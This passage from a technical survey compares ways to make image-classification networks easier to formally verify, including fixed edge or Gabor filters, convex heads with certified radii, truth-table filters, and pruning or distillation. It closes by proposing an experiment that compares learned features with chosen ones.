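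The features in these networks were all learned, so the saving does not depend on choosing them. The saving from a simpler head does not depend on it either. Guidotti and Leofante removed 1,536 ReLUs from a CIFAR-10 network by replacing its dense layers with a linear classifier, while keeping its learned features.

Chosen filters offer exact relations between responses, which learned filters usually lack. The eight compass filters form four pairs with opposite signs, so without a bias the sign of one response determines the state of both ReLUs in its pair. A verifier that uses this fact has at most 2,704 cases to decide in the first layer instead of 5,408. However, this only removes the extra work created by including every filter twice, since four learned filters would also produce 2,704 ReLUs.

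### A certificate from a convex head

Some designs avoid case splitting by restricting the network so that a formula gives the proof. *Asymmetric certified robustness via feature-convex neural networks* (Pfrommer, 2023) describes one that closely resembles the proposal to fix the features and train the head. A simple feature map φ turns the image into features, and a learned head g turns these into one score. A positive score means the first class and a negative score the second. The feature map must have a known Lipschitz constant, Lip(φ), and the head must be convex, meaning its graph never curves downwards.

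A network of ReLUs is convex if the weights that combine the ReLU outputs are non-negative. This is because ReLU is a convex function that never decreases, and adding convex functions with non-negative weights gives another convex function. Training must keep these weights non-negative but can otherwise proceed as usual.

A convex function never falls below any of its tangent planes. Let v = φ(x) be the features of the original image x, and v′ = φ(x′) those of a changed image x′. Then

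g(v′) ≥ g(v) + ∇g(v) · (v′ − v),

where ∇g(v) is the gradient, the list of slopes of g at v. The last term can lower the score by at most ‖∇g(v)‖* · ‖v′ − v‖. Here ‖·‖ is the chosen measure of distance and ‖·‖* is its dual norm, which is the matching measure for gradients. If distance means the largest change in any one number, the dual norm is the sum of the absolute slopes. The feature map limits how far the features can move:

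‖v′ − v‖ ≤ Lip(φ) · ‖x′ − x‖.

Putting the two bounds together gives

g(φ(x′)) ≥ g(φ(x)) − ‖∇g(φ(x))‖* · Lip(φ) · ‖x′ − x‖.

The right-hand side stays positive, and the class stays the same, as long as ‖x′ − x‖ is less than

r(x) = g(φ(x)) / (Lip(φ) · ‖∇g(φ(x))‖*).

Suppose the score is 2, the absolute slopes add up to 50 and Lip(φ) is 1. The radius is then 0.04, so changing each pixel by less than 0.04, or about 10/255, cannot alter the class. The radius does not depend on the number of unstable ReLUs.

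The formula works only for images with a positive score. Proving that a negative score stays negative requires an upper bound on g, and a tangent plane gives only a lower bound. For example, the convex function g(v) = max(−1, 100v − 1) has value −1 and slope 0 at v = −0.001, so its tangent there is −1 everywhere, but g is positive when v exceeds 0.01.

Pfrommer argues that one class is enough for many uses. In spam filtering, for example, attackers only try to make spam look like ordinary mail. One class might also be enough for an obstacle detector if missing an obstacle is far more dangerous than a false alarm. It is not enough for a classifier for ten digits or a network that must steer correctly in both directions.

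Computing a certified radius takes milliseconds, since it needs only one forward and one backward pass through the network. Pfrommer reports that other certification methods take several seconds even on small networks. When classifying CIFAR-10 images as cats or dogs, the method gave competitive certified radii for distance measured as the sum of all pixel changes. Pfrommer describes the radii for Euclidean distance and for the largest change per pixel as comparable to those of other methods.

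Restricting the head to be convex can lower accuracy. Without a feature map, a convex network correctly classified only 73.4% of the cat and dog images it was trained on, where guessing would give 50%. Pfrommer's team proved that some convex classifier gets all these training images right, but nobody had found a way to train one, and Pfrommer poses this as an open problem.

A chosen feature map can help here because it lets the network separate images that no convex region of pixel values could separate. The scattering transform would meet the requirement, since its Lipschitz constant is at most 1 for Euclidean distance. But the formula depends only on the Lipschitz constant, not on what the features mean, so a learned feature map with an equally small constant would give an equally valid certificate.

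### Gabor layers and measured robustness

Gabor filters make it easier to calculate a Lipschitz constant because each one follows a formula. Pérez, Alfarra and colleagues (2019), in *Gabor Layers Enhance Network Robustness*, replaced up to the first three layers of several standard networks with Gabor filters. They fixed the orientations and let training adjust the other parameters. They also derived an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of a single filter:

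L = (1 + N · e^(−σ²m²)) · (1 + N′ · e^(−σ²γ²n²)).

N and N′ are the numbers of non-zero grid coordinates along the filter's two axes, and m and n are the smallest distances of those coordinates from the centre. A larger σ makes the filter narrower, and γ sets how elongated it is. The bound holds because a convolution cannot magnify an image by more than the sum of the filter's absolute weights. The wave in a Gabor filter never exceeds 1 in absolute value, so the bound depends only on how the filter fades away from its centre.

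For an upright 3×3 filter with coordinates −1, 0 and 1 and γ = 1, the bound is (1 + 2e^(−σ²))², which is about 3.0 when σ = 1 and about 1.07 when σ = 2. As σ increases further, the filter shrinks to a single pixel and the bound approaches 1. Pérez and colleagues added a term to the training loss that rewards large values of σ, and so favours filters that do less filtering.

The bound does not cover the whole layer, because each filter also has a learned scale that multiplies its Lipschitz constant, and a learned 1×1 convolution follows. A guarantee for the network would need limits on these weights and on every later layer. Pérez and colleagues used the bound to guide training and did not compute any certificates.

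Instead, they measured robustness with an attack called projected gradient descent. It changes an image in 200 small steps, each chosen to increase the network's error, and they repeated it from ten random starting points. The table gives results for VGG16, a 16-layer network, with three Gabor layers and pixel changes of up to 8/255.

| VGG16 | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, attacked | CIFAR-100, ordinary | CIFAR-100, attacked |
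|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary layers | 92.0% | 23.6% | 67.5% | 18.5% |
| Gabor layers | 91.4% | 30.1% | 64.5% | 25.8% |
| Gabor layers, with the added loss term | – | 30.7% | – | 26.6% |

Gabor layers raised accuracy under attack by about seven points on both datasets, but lowered ordinary accuracy by 0.7 points on CIFAR-10 and 3.1 on CIFAR-100. The added loss term raised accuracy under attack by less than one further point. The loss term had a much larger effect on a small MNIST network, where it raised accuracy under attack from 7.9% to 22.7% for pixel changes of up to 0.2.

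These figures are only upper limits on certified accuracy, and the results contain evidence that the attack missed some successful changes. An ordinary AlexNet on CIFAR-100 kept 4.80% accuracy with changes of up to 8/255 and 5.37% with changes of up to 16/255, but true robustness cannot increase with the limit, because the larger limit allows every change that the smaller one does. Certified accuracy could therefore be far lower than these figures.

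A more robust network has more true properties for a verifier to prove. Pérez and colleagues also found that the Gabor layers usually had smaller Lipschitz constants than the layers they replaced. Both points make it plausible that a verifier would do better on these networks, but the experiments did not include one.

### Filters small enough to list every case

*Truth-Table Net* (Benamira, Peyrin and Hooi, 2022) makes learned filters easier to verify by limiting the number of inputs to each one. The network first turns every pixel into 0 or 1 by comparing it with a threshold. Each filter then takes at most nine of these binary values and outputs another 0 or 1. Nine binary inputs have only 2⁹ = 512 combinations, so a program can try them all and record the results in a table. The filter's weights can be any real numbers, because the table describes the filter completely.

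One of their examples is a 2×2 filter that computes 10x₀ − x₁ + 3x₂ − 5x₃ and outputs 1 if the result is positive. Listing all 16 cases shows that it follows the rule

x₀ = 1, or both x₂ = 1 and x₃ = 0.

The second pixel, x₁, has no effect. Once every filter is a rule of this kind, the whole network becomes a logical formula. A SAT solver, a general-purpose solver for such formulas, can then decide whether a property holds.

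Deeper layers have many channels, which would make the tables too large. A 2×2 filter on 32 channels has 128 inputs. Benamira and colleagues therefore divide the channels into groups and connect each filter to only one group. With 16 groups, the same filter has eight inputs.

To prove local robustness, the method marks every binary pixel that the permitted changes could flip as "unknown". It then checks in each table whether the unknown inputs can affect the output. In the example above, if x₀ is certain to be 1, the output is 1 whatever the other pixels are, so the filter can be left out of the problem. Such a filter resembles a stable ReLU. For MNIST with changes of up to 0.3, the remaining formulas had about 4,000 clauses on average, compared with about 21,000 for an earlier kind of network whose weights were all restricted to two values.

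| Dataset and largest pixel change | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Certified accuracy, best binary-weight network |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 98.3% | 97.1% | 91.7% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 97.4% | 86.2% | 77.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 49.2% | 34.3% | 32.2% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 31.1% | 23.1% | 22.6% |

The solver finished every case, in well under a second on average. The design works well on MNIST, but its ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 is very low. One of the convolutional networks in VNN-COMP 2026 had nearly twice the certified accuracy as this design with changes of up to 2/255. Benamira and colleagues also trained a version for ImageNet with 48 inputs per filter, which reached 45.9% accuracy. That version's tables are too large to convert into formulas in practice, so nobody can verify it this way.

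Benamira and colleagues also trained a binary-weight network with the same layout as one of their truth-table networks. On MNIST with changes of up to 0.3, the truth-table network had 80.4% certified accuracy and the binary-weight network 49.5%. The truth-table network took longer to verify, at 0.57 seconds per image compared with 0.01, so its higher certified accuracy came from being right and robust on more images rather than from quicker proofs.

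A designer could choose the filters in such a network, but the tables would be no smaller, because an edge filter over nine binary pixels has the same 512 cases as a learned filter. The advantage is that a designer can inspect and edit the rules. Benamira and colleagues deleted some rules that they judged to result from overfitting, which raised certified accuracy by 0.43 points on MNIST and 0.29 on CIFAR-10, while ordinary accuracy fell by less than 0.1 points. A designer could also write a rule by hand, and the formula would then contain exactly the intended definition.

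### Making a learned network easier to verify

Several methods make verification easier while still learning the features from data, so any benefit from imposed features should be compared with theirs. The largest reported savings come from removing layers. *Refactoring Neural Networks for Verification* (Shriver, Xu and colleagues, 2019) does this to DAVE-2, a network that computes a steering angle from a camera image. The paper's tool deletes layers that a developer selects, then trains the smaller network to reproduce the original's outputs. This training, known as distillation, relearns all the remaining features.

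They wrote ten properties, each requiring the steering angle to stay within 10 degrees of the correct one when the pixels of a particular test image change slightly. They then ran the verifier Neurify on the original network and on 16 smaller versions. In the table, the error is the mean squared difference between a smaller network's steering outputs and the original's.

| Version of DAVE-2 | Neurons | Error | Speed-up | Result for the ten properties |
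|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 82,669 | 0 | – | All unknown |
| Two dense layers removed | 81,405 | 0.003 | 3.6 times | All proved |
| Two convolutional layers removed | 77,933 | 0.005 | – | 6 proved, 3 unknown, 1 timeout |
| Three convolutional layers removed | 74,045 | 0.008 | 6.3 times | All settled |
| Four convolutional layers removed | 56,621 | 0.008 | 9.4 times | All proved |
| All but one computing layer removed | 11 | 0.062 | – | All proved |

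Removing two dense layers eliminated only 1.5% of the neurons, but it cut verification time by almost three-quarters and made all ten properties provable. Fewer layers mean less accumulated over-approximation, so a shallower network can be much easier to verify even if it is almost as large. This result suggests that simplifying the head could help verification, whatever features the head uses.

Neurify never produced an answer for the original network. It ran for an average of more than five and a half hours per property and then returned "unknown", so the speed-ups compare the time it took to fail with the time it took to succeed. Neurify also sometimes crashed on the original, and Shriver and colleagues reported the best of up to five attempts. Verifiers available in 2026 are much stronger and might narrow the gap.

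The number of properties proved can be a misleading measure of how well a network drives. The 11-neuron network in the last row of the table satisfied all ten properties, although it was a poor copy of the original. A network that always steered nearly straight ahead would pass any such test on a straight road. Imposing crude features could likewise produce many quick proofs about a network that drives badly.

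Proofs about these smaller networks do not apply to the original DAVE-2. That is acceptable if the smaller network replaces it, as a network with imposed features would. Ashok, Hashemi and colleagues (2020), in *DeepAbstract*, tried to keep the original network and transfer the proofs back to it. They looked for neurons in the same dense layer that gave similar outputs on a sample of images, kept one neuron from each group, and added the others' outgoing weights to it. If two neurons z₄ and z₅ are nearly equal, for example, then

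w₈z₄ + w₉z₅ ≈ (w₈ + w₉)z₄.

They then widened the verifier's bounds to allow for the differences within each group. Their MNIST test network had six hidden layers of 300 neurons each, and an over-approximating verifier proved it robust on 197 of 200 images in 48 minutes. The whole procedure, which removed 14.7% of the neurons, proved the original network robust on 195 images in 36 minutes, 25% less time.

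Merging more neurons soon made the allowances for the differences between them too large for proofs to carry over. With 18.1% of neurons removed, only 63 proofs carried over, and with 19.4% none did, although the verifier could still prove the smaller network robust on 196 images. Ashok and colleagues did not apply the method to convolutional layers. Chosen filters could suit it, because some relations between them, such as opposite signs, hold exactly for every image and would need no allowance.

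Another approach adjusts the weights after training. In *VNN*, Baninajjar, Rezine and Aminifar (2024) go through the trained network layer by layer and minimize the total size of the weights, which sets many of them to zero. On every image in a validation set, the predicted class must remain the same and each ReLU must stay in its original state, active or inactive. These conditions allow a standard linear-programming solver to find the best weights for each layer.

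With over-approximating verifiers, the share of images proved robust rose from 13.5% to 74.5% for an MNIST network with five hidden layers of 100 neurons and pixel changes of up to 0.02. With changes of up to 0.03, it rose from 0.5% to 38%, the 76-fold improvement that Baninajjar and colleagues highlight. Ordinary accuracy stayed in the same range. They also tested small convolutional networks that detect epileptic seizures. The number of verified samples rose up to 24-fold, but average accuracy fell from 85.7% to 82.5%.

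Zero weights alone do not explain these gains. Baninajjar and colleagues also examined nine published networks from which other researchers had deleted the smallest 10% to 90% of weights, and found them no easier to verify than the original. The zeros in a typical edge filter are therefore unlikely to help much.

A verifier may prove more properties of a network because the proofs are easier to find or because more of the properties are true. To separate these two explanations, Baninajjar and colleagues ran a complete verifier on their smallest network, with a limit of ten minutes per image. In each of the 1,800 cases, the verifier checked whether a change to one of 200 images could produce one particular wrong digit.

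| Original network | Adjusted: robust | Adjusted: not robust | Adjusted: timeout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust | 41 | 0 | 0 |
| Not robust | 269 | 275 | 261 |
| Timeout | 927 | 0 | 27 |

Timeouts fell from 954 to 288, so cases were easier to resolve for the adjusted network. It was also more robust, with no counterexample in 269 cases where the original network had a real one. The 927 cases that changed from a timeout to a proof could reflect easier proofs or greater robustness, because nobody knows whether the original network was robust in them.

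### The missing comparison

No published study appears to have replaced a convolutional network's learned features with chosen ones, retrained only its dense layers, and measured verification on the same task before and after. Each existing experiment lacks at least one of these elements. Pérez and colleagues compared Gabor layers with ordinary ones, but they trained the whole network and did no formal verification. Pfrommer's certificates depend on both the feature map and a convex head. The methods of Shriver, Ashok, Baninajjar and their colleagues all keep or relearn the original kind of features.

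A convincing comparison would need two networks with the same layout, one with learned filters and one with edge filters, because removing two dense layers from DAVE-2 was enough to change ten verification results from unknown to proved. If the edge-filter network had a smaller head, a faster proof could come entirely from that difference. A third version with fixed random filters would also be useful. If it were as easy to verify as the edge-filter version, the designer's choice of filters would not explain the easier proofs.

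Training is harder to match, because an ordinary network trains its filters and head together, whereas the new head trains on frozen features. This difference alone can change how many properties are true. One remedy is to freeze the learned filters too and retrain an identical head on them, so that both heads are trained the same way and only the filters differ. The biases also need attention because, according to the flat-patch calculation, edge filters without a bias should do badly on images with plain backgrounds.

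A fair comparison uses the same queries and permitted changes for both networks, on images that both classify correctly. Otherwise the less accurate network might look better because it classifies only the easy images correctly. A property about edge responses would unfairly favor the edge-filter network, because a verifier could start from that network's head but would have to add the edge filters to the problem for the other network. Local robustness does not favor either network, but it leaves out the properties that motivated the change of features.

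The results should list proofs, counterexamples and timeouts separately, along with the number of unstable ReLUs in each layer. Fewer timeouts would show that the network was easier for the verifier to decide. More proofs with just as many timeouts would suggest that the network had become more robust, as partly happened with the networks that Baninajjar and colleagues adjusted. Existing verifiers are fast enough to run this experiment on small MNIST networks.
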